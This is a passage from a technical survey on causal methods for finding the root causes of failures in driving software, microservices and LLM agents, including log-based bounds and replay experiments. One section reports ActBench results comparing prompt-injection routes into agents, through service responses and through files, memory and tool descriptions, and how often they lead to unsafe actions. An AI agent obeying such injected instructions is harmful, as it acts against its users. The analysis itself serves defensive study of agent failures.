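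An experiment can test an arrow directly. Wang and colleagues do this with interventional root cause analysis (IRCA) on the perception software of Autoware, an open-source driving system. One version of the software has ten modules and combines data from a camera and a laser scanner. One neural network finds objects in the laser scan, another finds objects in the camera image, and a separate module groups nearby laser points into clusters. Later modules merge the results, estimate shapes and track objects over time.

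For each module, IRCA records four possible *fault modes*: missing a real object, reporting one that isn't there, misclassifying an object, and getting an object's position, size or speed wrong. The arrows come from the configuration, which determines where each module sends its output.

A module's output may be wrong only because its input was wrong. To test this, IRCA replaces a suspect module's output with the correct one, reruns the scene and checks whether the failure disappears. The correct output is available in simulation because the simulator has the position of every object. To keep timing differences from distorting the result, Wang and colleagues first check that the original failure recurs, then send the replacement at the module's usual rate.

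Testing every combination of modules would take too long, so IRCA prunes the graph in two stages. Where branches merge, it corrects the branch with the fewest modules behind it. If that fixes the merged output, IRCA drops the other branches from the search; otherwise, it drops the corrected branch.

This leaves a chain, say A → B → C → D, in which all four outputs are wrong. IRCA corrects A and B together. If the failure remains, C or D must be faulty, and a further test finds the fault in D. Because D spoils the final output whether or not A or B is also faulty, IRCA checks the output of B instead. If correcting A makes that output normal, A is a second cause, and B was only passing on bad data. An earlier method, AID, discards the first half of the chain at this point and so misses A.

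Wang and colleagues tested IRCA on seven groups of real faults that developers had reported to Autoware. They scored it by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged modules that were at fault) and recall (the share of at-fault modules that were flagged). IRCA averaged 95.39%, compared with 75% for AID, the next best method.

The 95.39% figure is generous because a failure can have several correct explanations, and the scoring compares IRCA's answer only with the one it matches best. In one failure, the car missed a truck because two branches of the system both went wrong. In one branch, the laser network didn't detect the truck. In the other, the clustering module grouped the truck's points wrongly, and the shape module then rejected it because the size limit for trucks was too low. Correcting either branch would have prevented the failure, so each is a separate necessary explanation.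 When Wang and colleagues compared IRCA's answer with every correct explanation and averaged the scores, F1 fell to 65% for the camera-and-laser system and 45% for the default laser-only one. IRCA is good at finding one set of repairs that would have prevented the failure, but it doesn't reliably list the alternatives.

They also injected faults into the software. Recall was 97.50% with a single fault. With two at once, it was 89.83%, compared with 48% for AID. The searches averaged about three interventions and under five minutes for the real faults.

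The method requires the correct output of every module it tests. These outputs are easy to get in a simulator, but Wang and colleagues relied on recorded logs and a person at the scene to determine them for two failures of a real car. An agent's plan for a research task has no known correct version to compare it with, and many different plans might be good.

IRCA also excludes faults along a path that cause the failure only in combination. Wang and colleagues found no such faults in Autoware's records and leave them as an open problem. Suppose A and C are harmful only together. Correcting A would end the failure while C's output was still wrong, so IRCA would rule out C as a cause. The engineer would have a working repair, but would not learn that repairing C would also have worked, or that C could combine with another fault later.

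### Testing arrows between an agent's errors

Hou, Pitre and colleagues (2026), in *EDGE*, deal with the missing answer key by having a language model write the corrections. The variables in their graph are types of error, such as a formatting error or stopping too early. An arrow means that one type of error makes another more likely later in the run. They build the graph from two collections of annotated agent runs, TRAIL with 148 and MAST with 393, in three stages:

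1. They keep an arrow from A to B if A comes first in at least 55% of the runs with both errors, and if B is at least 5 percentage points more common in runs with A than in runs without it. This leaves 27 arrows for TRAIL and 43 for MAST.
2. A statistical search removes arrows that add little and forbids loops, leaving 13 and 23.
3. For each remaining arrow, a language model rewrites the step where A first occurred so as to remove the error, and the run continues from there. The arrow passes if B disappears in more than 15% of the reruns in which A was successfully removed.

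On TRAIL, 12 of the 13 arrows passed, but on MAST only 11 of 23 did. This difference may be due more to how the arrows were tested than to the arrows themselves. Hou and colleagues could rerun the TRAIL agents, but for MAST they had to use a language model to simulate how the conversation would have continued. In about 70% of the MAST cases, the model acting as judge could not tell what had happened to B.

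The result for TRAIL is also weaker than it looks. Every rerun starts from a run in which B occurred, so B may disappear through random variation alone. The formula does not subtract how often this would happen if the agent reran the same step uncorrected. At least one of the 13 arrows had only one usable rerun. The same language model, GPT-4o, wrote the corrections and judged their effects.

The reruns also keep every tool output unchanged. If the correction improves a search query, the agent still receives the results of the old query. The test therefore measures a direct effect through the agent's reasoning and misses any effect that runs through its tools.

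Hou and colleagues use a larger graph to help language models spot errors in a log. It includes the arrows confirmed by reruns and strong correlations that have not been confirmed this way. With this graph, Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 score for identifying error types on one part of TRAIL rose from 34% to 42%. But Hou and colleagues warn that the arrows based only on correlation "are not all causal", may wrongly suggest that an error spread, and may not hold for other kinds of task. They recommend using the smaller graph of tested arrows to decide which error to repair first.

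### When the graph is wrong or incomplete

Most evidence on how much a wrong graph matters comes from cloud applications, which are made of many small services that call one another. Pham, Ha and Zhang (2024), in *Root Cause Analysis for Microservices based on Causal Inference*, compared nine causal discovery methods and 21 root-cause analysis methods. They found much room for improvement and warned that methods that succeed on synthetic data may not do so on real systems.

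A missing arrow can lead an analyst to blame a working component. Suppose a faulty search tool spoils both an agent's summary and its final answer, but the graph has no arrow from the tool to the answer. Changes in the summary then don't fully explain why the answer got worse, so the analyst may conclude that the answering step has broken too. A false arrow can hide a real fault by adding another possible explanation for a change. Rahman, Lee and colleagues (2026) prove in *Beyond Conditional Independence* that adding arrows never increases the smallest number of root causes needed to explain the data.

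The paper's own method, RCA-DCM, treats a root cause as a variable whose structural equation changed between normal operation and the failure. It trains neural networks to reproduce the data from both periods while keeping one variable's equation the same in both. If the networks cannot fit the data this way, that equation must have changed. The method repeats this test for each variable.

Rahman and colleagues gave the method deliberately wrong graphs for 100 simulated systems. With the true graph, it identified the exact set of root causes in 84% to 88% of cases. Adding 50% more links, all false, left the success rate at 84%. Deleting half of all links, including those that mark hidden common causes, reduced it to 76%, the only statistically significant change. For this method, a false link seems safer than a missing one. The systems had only six observed variables, so the result may not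 hold for larger systems.

They also compared methods on two test applications, with 125 injected failures in each. The table shows how often each method's first choice was right:

| Method | Graph supplied | Sock Shop | Online Boutique |
|---|---|---|---|
| RCA-DCM | generic stand-in | 88% | 78% |
| NSigma | none | 75% | 70% |
| BARO | none | 74% | 62% |
| CIRCA | true call graph, reversed | 65% | 52% |
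| RCG | true call graph, reversed | 54% | 71% |
| RCD | none, learns from data | 38% | 49% |

Having the true call graph did not guarantee success. On Sock Shop, both methods that had it did worse than NSigma, which just looks for the measurement furthest from its normal range. This may be because a call graph leaves out influences such as the flood of requests that exhausted the database. On Online Boutique, RCA-DCM's leads over RCG and NSigma were not statistically significant.

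NSigma works when the faulty service is also the most abnormal one. Rahman and colleagues simulated systems in which effects often grew as they spread, so a healthy variable moved more than a faulty one in about 60% of cases. With ten variables, NSigma found the exact set of root causes 14% of the time, compared with 54% for RCA-DCM. Knowing whether faults in a system tend to grow or fade as they spread can therefore help an engineer choose a method.

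### Feedback

A causal graph normally has no loops, but many AI systems do. Consider agents that send requests to a service and retry any request that fails. Failures cause retries, and retries cause more failures. Let $N$ be the number of new requests per second, $L_t$ the total number in second $t$, $F_t$ the number that fail and $C_t$ the number the service can handle. Then

$$F_t = \max(0,\; L_t - C_t), \qquad L_{t+1} = N + F_t.$$

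Suppose the service can normally handle 100 requests a second, but goes down completely for one second. What happens next depends on $N$. The last column of the table shows what an analyst would get by dropping the time subscripts and treating the loop as two simultaneous equations:

| New requests per second | Failures after the outage | Failures if we ignore time |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | fade away, lasting eight more seconds | 0 |
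| 100 | continue at 100 a second indefinitely | any number fits |
| 110 | grow by 10 every second | no solution |

At 100 new requests a second, the outage is the root cause of the failure. The failure continues after the service is restored, but stopping all retries for one second ends it. Jha and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a brief database outage leaves a client application permanently stuck.

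The standard remedy is to *unroll* the graph over time, giving each variable a separate copy for each time step. Arrows may run only within a step or to a later one. In the retry example, failures in second 1 cause extra requests in second 2, which cause failures in second 2, so no loop remains.

Unrolling the graph over time multiplies the number of variables, so ten variables over 50 steps become 500. A single run gives only one observation of each, so the analyst usually has to assume that the same equations apply at every step. The log also needs time stamps fine enough to show which change came first. The analyst must specify when an intervention applies, because blocking retries for one second and blocking them permanently are different repairs.

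Hou and colleagues avoid loops in the causal graph more simply, by counting only the first occurrence of each type of error. But if a formatting error makes an agent lose an instruction, and the lost instruction leads to more formatting errors, their graph can include an arrow for only one of these effects.

### Changing connections and coordination

The modules of a self-driving car have fixed connections, at least within one configuration. But an AI agent may choose its tools during a run, or start other agents and give them tasks, so two runs of the same system can have different causal graphs.

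One option is to draw a separate graph for each run from its recorded messages. This shows the connections the run used, but a changed run might use others. For example, a correction at step 5 could lead the agent to call a tool that it did not call in the original run. Another option is to draw a single large graph with an on/off variable for each possible connection. Ten agents that can all message one another have 90 possible connections at every step, and most of them will appear too rarely in the logs to estimate their effects.

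Coordination can also make agents' decisions dependent without any message between them. For example, two agents might each skip a check because their instructions suggest that the other will do it. A graph based on messages has no arrow between the two decisions and omits their common cause, the instructions. Adding the instructions as a variable fixes this. STPA helps here because its analysts ask what each controller believes about the rest of the system.

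Adaptation is harder to deal with. If an operator makes one agent check its work more carefully, a second agent that sees this may check less. The change then alters two structural equations instead of one, so predictions from the original graph overstate the benefit. Measuring the combined effect requires testing the whole group, which takes many more runs than testing one agent.

### Badly chosen variables

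A graph can also mislead because its variables are too coarse. Jha and colleagues describe a product catalogue that runs as three copies on different machines. A request to one copy failed while a request to another succeeded. An analyst who represents the catalogue as a single variable might look for a bug in its code, when the cause could be a memory shortage on one machine.

The choice of system boundary also affects which component engineers identify as the root cause. In a second example from Jha and colleagues, a fault in a program that checks account balances spreads through a payment service to an online shop. The shop's engineers cannot see inside the payment service, so they would reasonably name it as the root cause, while engineers who can see the whole system would name the balance checker.

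Turning a number into a yes-or-no variable can lead a causal discovery algorithm to add a false arrow to the graph. Suppose longer documents make an agent's input longer, and longer inputs make the agent fail more often. If the log records only whether the input exceeded 100,000 tokens, the inputs above that threshold still vary in length, so the ones from longer documents will still fail more often. The algorithm may then add an arrow from document length straight to failure, although document length affects failure only through input length. Haghighat and Janzing point out that this can happen in any chain of three variables.

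Interventions on such a variable are ambiguous too. Cutting an input from 100,001 tokens to 99,999 changes "long" to "short" and will hardly affect the failure rate, while cutting it to 2,000 may affect it a lot. Haghighat and Janzing address this by defining "make it short" as choosing a length at random from the short inputs that normally occur. This gives the intervention a definite meaning, but the result is an average over typical short inputs, so an engineer may not be able to use it to predict the effect of a particular cut.

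Analysts can also go wrong by including only unusual events in the graph. Haghighat and Janzing give an abstract example that we can apply to an agent with a script for deleting old files. Half of the agent's tasks are on a test system, where it always runs the script. The other half are on a live system, where it runs the script only 1% of the time and destroys something important each time. The script therefore runs in 50.5% of all tasks and does damage in 0.5%, so about 1% of its runs end in damage. Running the script on every task would do damage 50% of the time, but an analyst whose graph included only the script and the damage would estimate about 1%. Being on the live system is ordinary, so an analyst who filters the log for anomalies before drawing the graph would leave out the variable that explains the damage.

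## What logs alone can establish about a cause

An engineer who can't rerun an agent may still have a log of thousands of its past runs. Four problems can spoil a causal conclusion drawn from such a log, and collecting more runs in the same way fixes none of them. Something unlogged may affect both the suspected cause and the failure. Some conditions may never occur together. The logged runs may be unrepresentative. Values may be missing for a reason related to the failure.

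### Different systems, same log

The general result behind these warnings is the *causal hierarchy theorem*, mentioned earlier. Bareinboim and colleagues proved that, for almost every structural causal model, information from one of Pearl's levels is not enough to answer every question at the next. "Almost every" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. The step from observation to intervention has no exceptions, so whatever system produced a log, some other possible system would produce the same log but respond differently to an intervention.

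One of their examples carries over to an agent that sometimes double-checks its answers. Suppose its tasks come in four equally common kinds, which nobody records:

| Kind of task | Double-checked? | Result in the log | Result if the agent always double-checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | success | success |
| B | yes | failure | failure |
| C | no | success | success |
| D | no | failure | success |

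Two systems can produce identical logs even though double-checking would help in only one of them. Suppose that in both logs, half the runs with double-checking succeed, and so do half the runs without it, but the agent never double-checks on tasks of kind D. In the first system, those are the only tasks where double-checking would help, and doing it on every task would raise the overall success rate from 50% to 75%. In the second, tasks of kind D fail either way, so the rate would stay at 50%.

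Logging every step doesn't remove this limit. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) proves that, unless the agent always takes a particular sequence of actions, more than one account of what that sequence would do fits the log exactly. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) reaches a similar conclusion using a different notion of "almost every". It shows that causal inference without substantive assumptions works only for a "meager" set of models, a topological term for a negligibly small set.

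The theorem still leaves room for answers that combine a log with stated assumptions, and for logs that restrict an answer without settling it.

### Closing the back door

The usual way to deal with confounding is to adjust for variables that block the *back-door paths*. A back-door path is a route in the causal graph between the suspected cause and the outcome that starts with an arrow into the cause. For the search tool, the only back-door path runs through the confounder, difficulty (tool use ← difficulty → failure).

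A set of logged variables meets the *back-door criterion* if it blocks every back-door path and includes nothing that the suspected cause affects. The weighted average from the first section then gives the effect. The second condition is easy to break by accident. For example, if searching makes the model's input longer, an analyst who adjusts for input length leaves out any harm the search tool does by lengthening the input.

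Bareinboim and colleagues show that the effect of any intervention can be computed from observations when the graph includes every common cause and the log records them all. They add that this assumption fails in most real situations. If a common cause is hidden, even a correct graph may not be enough to determine the effect. They construct two models with the same graph and the same observed data, but setting $X$ to 1 gives $Y = 1$ with probability 1/8 in one model and 5/8 in the other.

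### Conditions that never occur together

Adjustment compares runs with and without the search tool at each level of difficulty, so it needs some of both at every level, a condition called *overlap*. If the agent used the tool on every hard task, the log would contain no hard tasks without it, and their failure rate without the tool could be anything from 0% to 100%. If half the tasks were easy and 10% of those failed without the tool, the overall failure rate with the tool switched off could be anywhere from 5% to 55%.

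Agents are prone to this problem because their instructions often consist of such rules. Adjusting for more variables makes it worse. Ten yes-or-no variables define 1,024 combinations, and each one that occurs needs runs of both kinds. A regression program will usually print an estimate anyway by extrapolating from the combinations that did occur, so the estimate's accuracy depends on the formula the analyst picked.

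### How runs get into the log

Suppose the search tool logs every run that calls it, while the operator saves the other runs only when they fail. With the numbers from the first section, the combined log has 500 runs with the tool, of which 125 failed, and 80 runs without it, all of which failed. The failure rate is 25% with the tool and 100% without, so the tool appears to cut failures by three quarters. Adjusting for difficulty doesn't correct this, because every logged run without the tool failed, whether the task was hard or easy.

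A log has *selection bias* when both tool use and the outcome affect whether a run is saved. An analyst who knows how runs were selected can correct for this by weighting them. For example, if the operator saves every failure and a random tenth of the successes, counting each saved success ten times restores the original rates, apart from chance variation. Weighting cannot recover runs that had no chance of being saved.

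Collections of failures and databases of AI incidents are both common cases. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, criticize the habit of having a person or a language model label finished transcripts and then treating the labels as causes. They note that MAST's researchers, whose annotated agent runs were described earlier, also found failures to verify work in many successful runs. If 60% of failed runs skipped a check, that is evidence against skipping checks only if a smaller share of successful runs did the same.

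### The search tool with difficulty unlogged

If the difficulty column is missing from the log of 1,000 runs, the engineer sees only that 125 of 500 runs failed with the tool and 80 of 500 failed without it. The back-door path through difficulty stays open because the log has no variable the engineer can adjust for to block it.

The log still limits the answer. Sjölander (2020), in *A note on a sensitivity analysis for unmeasured confounding*, sets out the argument, which follows one by the statistician James Robins. The failure rate with the tool on every task has two parts:

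$$P(F=1 \mid do(T=1)) = P(F=1 \mid T=1)\,P(T=1) + q\,P(T=0).$$

The first part covers runs that did use the tool, and it comes straight from the log: 25% × 0.5 = 12.5%. The second covers runs that did not. Here $q$ is the share of them that would have failed if they had used the tool, which nobody observed. It lies between 0 and 1, so this part adds between 0 and 50 points. The same steps work for switching the tool off:

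| | Known from the log | Unknown part | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool on every task | 25% × 0.5 = 12.5% | 0 to 50 points | 12.5% to 62.5% |
| Tool on no task | 16% × 0.5 = 8% | 0 to 50 points | 8% to 58% |

At best, then, the tool changes the failure rate by 12.5 − 58 = −45.5 points, and at worst by 62.5 − 8 = +54.5 points. The true effect in this invented example, a fall of 7.5 points, is well inside that range.

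The range is 100 points wide, half of the 200 points possible with no data. When the cause and the outcome are both yes-or-no, the range is always this wide and always includes zero. Without further assumptions, therefore, no log of this kind can establish whether a tool helps or harms, however many runs it contains.

Sjölander calls such bounds "assumption-free", except for the assumption that a run in which the agent happened to search turned out as it would have if the operator had forced the search. This assumption may fail for agents, because an operator who forces searches by adding an instruction to the prompt may change more than whether the agent searches.

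Assumptions narrow the range. Suppose the engineer is confident that the agent tends to search on tasks that are more likely to fail with or without the tool. Then at most 25% of the runs without the tool would have failed if they had used it, and at least 16% of the runs with the tool would have failed if they had not. The failure rate would be between 12.5% and 25% with the tool on every task, and between 16% and 58% with it on none. The effect therefore lies between −45.5 and +9 points. The tool could still raise the failure rate, but by no more than the 9-point gap in the raw log.

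### How strong a hidden common cause would have to be

An alternative to bounding the effect is to calculate how strong a hidden common cause would have to be to produce the association by itself, which is a form of *sensitivity analysis*. *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research* (VanderWeele and Ding, 2017) expresses this required strength as a single number, the *E-value*.

The starting point is the observed risk ratio. Runs with the tool fail 25/16 = 1.5625 times as often as runs without it. Two numbers describe the hidden factor:

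- $a$ is its link with tool use. For each level of the factor, take how common it is among runs with the tool, divided by how common it is among runs without. The largest of these ratios is $a$.
- $b$ is its link with failure. It is the largest ratio between the failure rates at any two levels of the factor, among runs that are alike in whether they used the tool.

A hidden factor of this strength can inflate the risk ratio by at most

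$$B = \frac{ab}{a+b-1}.$$

The E-value is the strength at which $B$ just equals the observed ratio when $a$ and $b$ are the same. Writing $x$ for both and $RR$ for the observed risk ratio gives $x^2/(2x-1) = RR$, or $x^2 - 2RR\,x + RR = 0$. The relevant solution is

$$x = RR + \sqrt{RR\,(RR-1)} = 1.5625 + 0.9375 = 2.5.$$

A hidden factor could account for the whole association if it were 2.5 times as common in runs with the tool and multiplied the failure rate by 2.5, but not if both numbers were lower. One number can be lower if the other is higher. For example, a factor twice as common in runs with the tool would have to multiply the failure rate by about 3.6.

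Task difficulty easily meets this threshold. Hard tasks make up 80% of the runs with the tool and 20% of the others, so $a = 4$. With the tool on, hard tasks fail six times as often as easy ones, so $b = 6$. That gives $B = 24/9$, or about 2.7, which is enough to turn an apparent increase in failures into a decrease. An engineer without the difficulty column would not know these figures, but could reasonably guess that some property of the tasks is linked this strongly to both searching and failing.

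For comparison, VanderWeele and Ding discuss a study in which babies fed only formula were 3.9 times as likely to die of respiratory infection as babies fed only breast milk. This association is much harder to explain away, because its E-value is 7.2 even after the study adjusted for family income, education and other factors.

VanderWeele and Ding also recommend computing an E-value for the end of the confidence interval nearest to 1, to allow for chance. For the search tool, the 95% interval runs from about 1.2 to 2.0, and the E-value for its lower end is 1.7. With more runs and the same failure rates, this E-value would rise towards 2.5 but not above it.

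A hidden factor that reaches the E-value does not necessarily explain the association, since a rare factor, for example, would distort the result less. The E-value is still not too pessimistic, because Sjölander proves that a true effect of zero is always logically possible at this strength. He also cites a warning that many hidden factors can have a large combined effect. For an agent, these might include the vagueness of the question, the user's language and the time of day, none of them important by itself. The E-value covers only confounding, so selection and missing data need separate checks.

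### When two components share a hidden cause

A hidden common cause can also make it unclear which component is at fault. Suppose an agent's summarizing step feeds its answering step, and the vagueness of the question, which nobody logs, affects both. After a software update the answers get worse, even among runs with equally good summaries. That would normally point to the answering step, but the update may have changed only the summarizer, and so changed which questions get good summaries. Rahman and colleagues show that tests of independence cannot determine in this situation whether only the first component changed or both did.

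Another test can sometimes distinguish between them. Suppose that before the update 70% of all runs had a good summary and a right answer, and that after it 60% had a good summary and a wrong answer. If the answering step had not changed, at least 70% of runs would have to be of a kind where a good summary leads to a right answer, and at least 60% of a kind where it leads to a wrong one. No run can be of both kinds, but the shares add up to 130%, so the answering step must have changed as well, provided the mix of questions stayed the same. Statisticians call this test the *instrumental inequality*. When the shares add up to 100% or less, both explanations remain possible.

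### Values that are missing because of the failure

An agent that crashes may never write its final status. The runs that do have a status then make the agent look more reliable than it is.

*Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (Mohan and Pearl, 2018) adds the reasons for missing values to the causal graph, which is then called a *missingness graph*. Each variable with missing values gets a companion variable, which is 1 when the value is missing and 0 when it is present. Arrows point to the companion variable from whatever causes the value to be missing.

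Mohan and Pearl give the example of a school survey in which some pupils don't reveal their weight. If older teenagers refuse because they are rebellious, age causes the missing data. The school has everyone's age on record, so an analyst can calculate the obesity rate at each age from the pupils who answered, then average those rates in proportion to the number of pupils of each age. If obese pupils refuse because they are embarrassed, obesity itself causes the missing data. Mohan and Pearl show that no method can then recover the joint distribution of age, gender and obesity, however large the survey.

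Suppose people grade the search agent's answers on a random 80% of the hard tasks and a random 20% of the easy ones. Of the 500 answers they grade, 137 are failures, or 27.4%. Whether an answer is graded depends only on the task's difficulty, which the log records, so we can recover the true failure rate. Hard tasks fail 32% of the time and easy ones 9%. There are equally many of each, so the true rate is the average, 20.5%.

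Suppose instead that failure causes the gaps. Of 1,000 runs, the log lists 750 as successes and 50 as failures, and 200 have no status because something stopped the agent from writing it. If all 200 failed, the failure rate is 25%. If none did, it is 5%. The log is consistent with both rates, so using a program to fill in the missing values would only mean assuming one of them.

A further variable can sometimes make it possible to recover the true rate in such a case. Mohan and Pearl give an example in which whether income is recorded depends on income itself, but work experience is recorded for everyone. Suppose the agent's system logs every memory warning, even in runs that crash, and that among runs with the same outcome, those with and without warnings are equally likely to lose their status. Warnings appear in 60% of the recorded failures, 10% of the recorded successes and 20% of all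 runs. If $p$ is the true failure rate, then $0.6p + 0.1(1-p) = 0.2$, which gives $p = 20\%$.

All this depends on the right missingness graph, which the data can only partly test. When two or more variables have gaps, an analyst can look for evidence that the gaps depend on something other than the fully recorded variables, but finding none doesn't rule this out. Mohan and Pearl also show that no algorithm can decide from data alone whether a quantity is recoverable, because two graphs can fit the same data even when the quantity is recoverable under only one of them. A more direct remedy is to follow up a random sample of the missing cases. For the crashed runs, an analyst might ask 40 of the 200 users what happened.

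### A benchmark with all four problems

Pakhomov and Nijkamp faced all of these difficulties with data from ActBench, a collection of 24,000 recorded agent runs for studying unsafe behaviour. Each of its 300 task pairs has a harmless version and a version containing an attack. They wanted to know which route into the agent makes an attack most likely to end in an unsafe action.

Attacks succeeded at similar rates through responses from outside services (58%) and through local sources (56%), such as files in the agent's workspace, its stored memory and the descriptions of its tools. Service responses carried 84.9% of the successful attacks, but the benchmark's designers had put the attack in a service response in 225 of the 266 task pairs that Pakhomov and Nijkamp could label, or 84.6%, so service responses would carry about 85% of the successes even if the route made no difference. Their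 share of the successes is therefore not evidence that they are the more dangerous route or that an operator should guard them first.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp then adjusted for the type of unsafe behaviour and the method of attack. The odds of success (successes divided by failures) were 1.15 times as high for service responses, with a 95% interval from 0.63 to 2.02, so the data are compatible with either route being substantially worse.

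The checks show why adjustment couldn't rescue the comparison:

| Problem | In the ActBench data |
|---|---|
| Common causes | Agents failed 13.5% of the harmless versions of the service tasks and 8.8% of the harmless versions of the local ones, so the tasks differed before any attack |
| Overlap | Only one attack method occurred with both routes, in 195 service pairs and 12 local ones |
| Selection | They left out 34 task pairs because they could not determine the route |
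| Missing values | They could find where the agent first met the attack in 97% of service runs but only 69% of local ones |

The missing values were enough to reverse the ranking. Among runs where Pakhomov and Nijkamp could find the first contact, attacks succeeded 58% of the time through service responses and 66% through local sources. Attacks succeeded less often in runs where they could not find the first contact, at 40% for service attacks and 35% for local attacks.

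Before looking at any outcomes, they had required that first contact be found in at least 70% of runs for each route. Local sources fell 17 runs short of that threshold, so they declared the comparison impossible to evaluate. The 84.9% figure still describes the benchmark correctly, but it gives an operator no reason to guard one route before the other. Putting the same attack into both routes on the same tasks would test the difference directly, but that requires new runs.

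## Rerunning an AI agent to find the step that caused a failure

An investigator who still has the agent and its environment can change something partway through a failed run and replay the run from there. In much published work on failure attribution, a person or a language model instead reads the transcript and names the step that looks wrong.

### Reading the transcript

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark for finding errors by reading transcripts that later papers often use. It has 184 annotated failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Each label identifies an agent and its *decisive error*, a mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. If a run has several decisive errors, the label identifies the earliest.

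This definition is counterfactual, but three experts assigned the labels by reading the logs, without rerunning anything. The work took them 84 hours in total. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and settled those by discussion. The best method that Zhang and colleagues tested identified the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time.

Newer models do much better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested several in October 2026. On short runs, averaging 9 steps, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra did best, naming the labeled step 52% of the time. On longer runs, averaging 29 steps, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with 39%. The percentages match 33 of 63 runs and 11 of 28, so a single run changes the second score by almost 4 points.

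Some of the remaining disagreement may come from the labels. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, reviewed 29 of the benchmark's failures and found the label uncertain in 14, some of them for more than one reason:

- In nine, the agents had made several separate attempts at the task, each with its own error.
- In five, two agents shared the blame. In one case, a coordinating agent told a browsing agent to click a control that did not exist, and the browsing agent clicked an unrelated one without reporting the problem.
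- In seven, the reviewers saw no clear error at the labeled step.

GPT-5 agreed with the label in 53% of the 15 clear cases and 7% of the 14 uncertain ones.

A method can also score well without examining the run. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) found that a rule that always names the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time. In their customer-service data, the agent usually fails by giving up while the task is still possible, and the point where it gave up is by convention labeled as the failure step. They also used replay to look for a step after which the correct actions could no longer complete the task. Only 66 of 596 failures (11%) had one, and on such failures the last-step rule did little better than chance.

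### Restore, change one thing, continue, compare

Testing a suspected step by intervention takes five operations:

1. Restore the agent's message history and its environment to their state just before the step.
2. Change one thing. Shah's Causal Agent Replay allows five kinds of change: drawing the agent's action again, forcing a particular action, replacing a tool's result, editing the history, or switching to another model.
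3. Let the same agent continue to the end.
4. Repeat many times, since the agent samples its words at random.
5. Do the same number of reruns from the same point without the change, and compare the success rates.

The fifth is easy to skip, but Canale and Soulis (2026) show why it matters in *ReplayRCA*. They built a simulated back office for an online shop and collected 62 failed runs by small models. They had already excluded failures that often became successes when restarted at the agent's first irreversible action. Even so, 27.7% of reruns succeeded when they repeated the agent's own action at a random step and let the agent continue. An investigator who had changed something at those steps could easily have credited the change with the successes.

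In their benchmark, a language model reads a failed run and proposes one replacement action at one step. They score the proposal by its *causal repair*:

$$P(\text{success} \mid \text{new action at step } t) - P(\text{success} \mid \text{original action at step } t).$$

Thirteen models had average scores between 32 and 51 points. No difference between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. There were 5 failures, out of 62, that no model repaired.

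Canale and Soulis used five reruns to estimate each of the two rates. That is enough for an average over 62 failures, but too few to judge a single failure. If a repair raises the success rate from 20% to 50%, an investigator needs about 40 reruns with the repair and 40 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level.

In all these reruns, the agent makes its later decisions again. Replaying its recorded actions instead keeps those decisions fixed, which helps to find the steps that produce a particular error. *VERSE* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reruns subsets of a failed run's recorded steps and keeps the few that still produce the same error. This cut the median failed run from 129 steps to 8, and the remaining steps come close to a sufficient explanation of the error. When the researchers planted a faulty step, a language model reading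 the traces identified that step or an adjacent one only 57.3% of the time.

### Why several different repairs can work

DoVer combines reading the log of a failed run with intervening in the run. A language model splits the log into separate attempts, suggests a faulty step in each, and writes a corrected plan or instruction. The system then restores the run at that step, makes the correction and continues from there. It repeats this three times for each suggestion. Ma and colleagues could not use the published Who&When logs because they contained the agents' messages but not the saved states needed to restart a run. The researchers had to run the tasks again to collect new failures.

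The tasks in the table come from AssistantBench and GAIA, two sets of questions that require web browsing. A suggestion counts as validated if at least two of its three reruns succeed. It counts as refuted if the agents carried out the change in at least two reruns but still made little or no progress.

| Tasks | Attempts tested | Reruns that succeeded | Validated | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
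| AssistantBench | 72 | 17.6% | 15.3% | 13.9% |
| GAIA, all levels | 99 | 17.6% | 16.2% | 21.2% |
| GAIA, easiest level | 63 | 27.5% | 34.9% | 23.8% |

Between 18% and 28% of reruns succeeded, and the tests confirmed or refuted roughly 30% to 60% of the suggestions. On a separate set of mathematics problems, 49% of reruns succeeded.

One refuted suggestion was for the browsing agent to open a file it had already opened. The agent did so and failed again. Most of the unsettled suggestions failed because the agents did not carry out the new instruction. In one case, the browsing agent had to jump to the bottom of an article but could only scroll a page at a time. After Ma and colleagues added a tool for this and improved the handling of PDF files, three previously unsettled cases became solvable.

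DoVer's success rates do not subtract the reruns that would have succeeded without any change. If unchanged reruns succeeded 27.7% of the time, as in Canale and Soulis's shop, at least two out of three reruns would succeed by chance 19% of the time. That is more than the share of suggestions DoVer validated on the two harder sets. Unchanged reruns may well succeed less often on DoVer's own tasks. Giving the agents another round after criticism of their final answer fixed none of 26 failures, although this is a different test from restarting them in the middle.

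Many failures have more than one effective repair, and not only those that need two faults together. If the agents make several attempts, fixing any one attempt may be enough. Canale and Soulis give an example in which an agent handling a late-delivery complaint failed because its email to the customer was missing or incomplete. The diagnosing models proposed changes at three different steps:

| Change | Successes with the change | Successes with the original action |
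|---|---|---|
| Step 34: look up a particular order | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Step 42: refund a different amount | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Step 43: send a different email | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The changes at steps 34 and 43 both seem to help, but a benchmark with one label per failure would have to mark one of them wrong. How often a model matches the labels therefore may not show how well it repairs failures. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came first when Canale and Soulis ranked the models by how often they chose the step most other models chose, but it was eighth by causal repair.

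### When one successful replacement proves little

*CausalFlow* tries three replacements for each step and holds the step responsible if at least one of them leads to success. Suppose an unchanged rerun from that step would succeed with probability $s$. Three replacements that make no difference will then produce at least one success with probability

$$1 - (1-s)^3.$$

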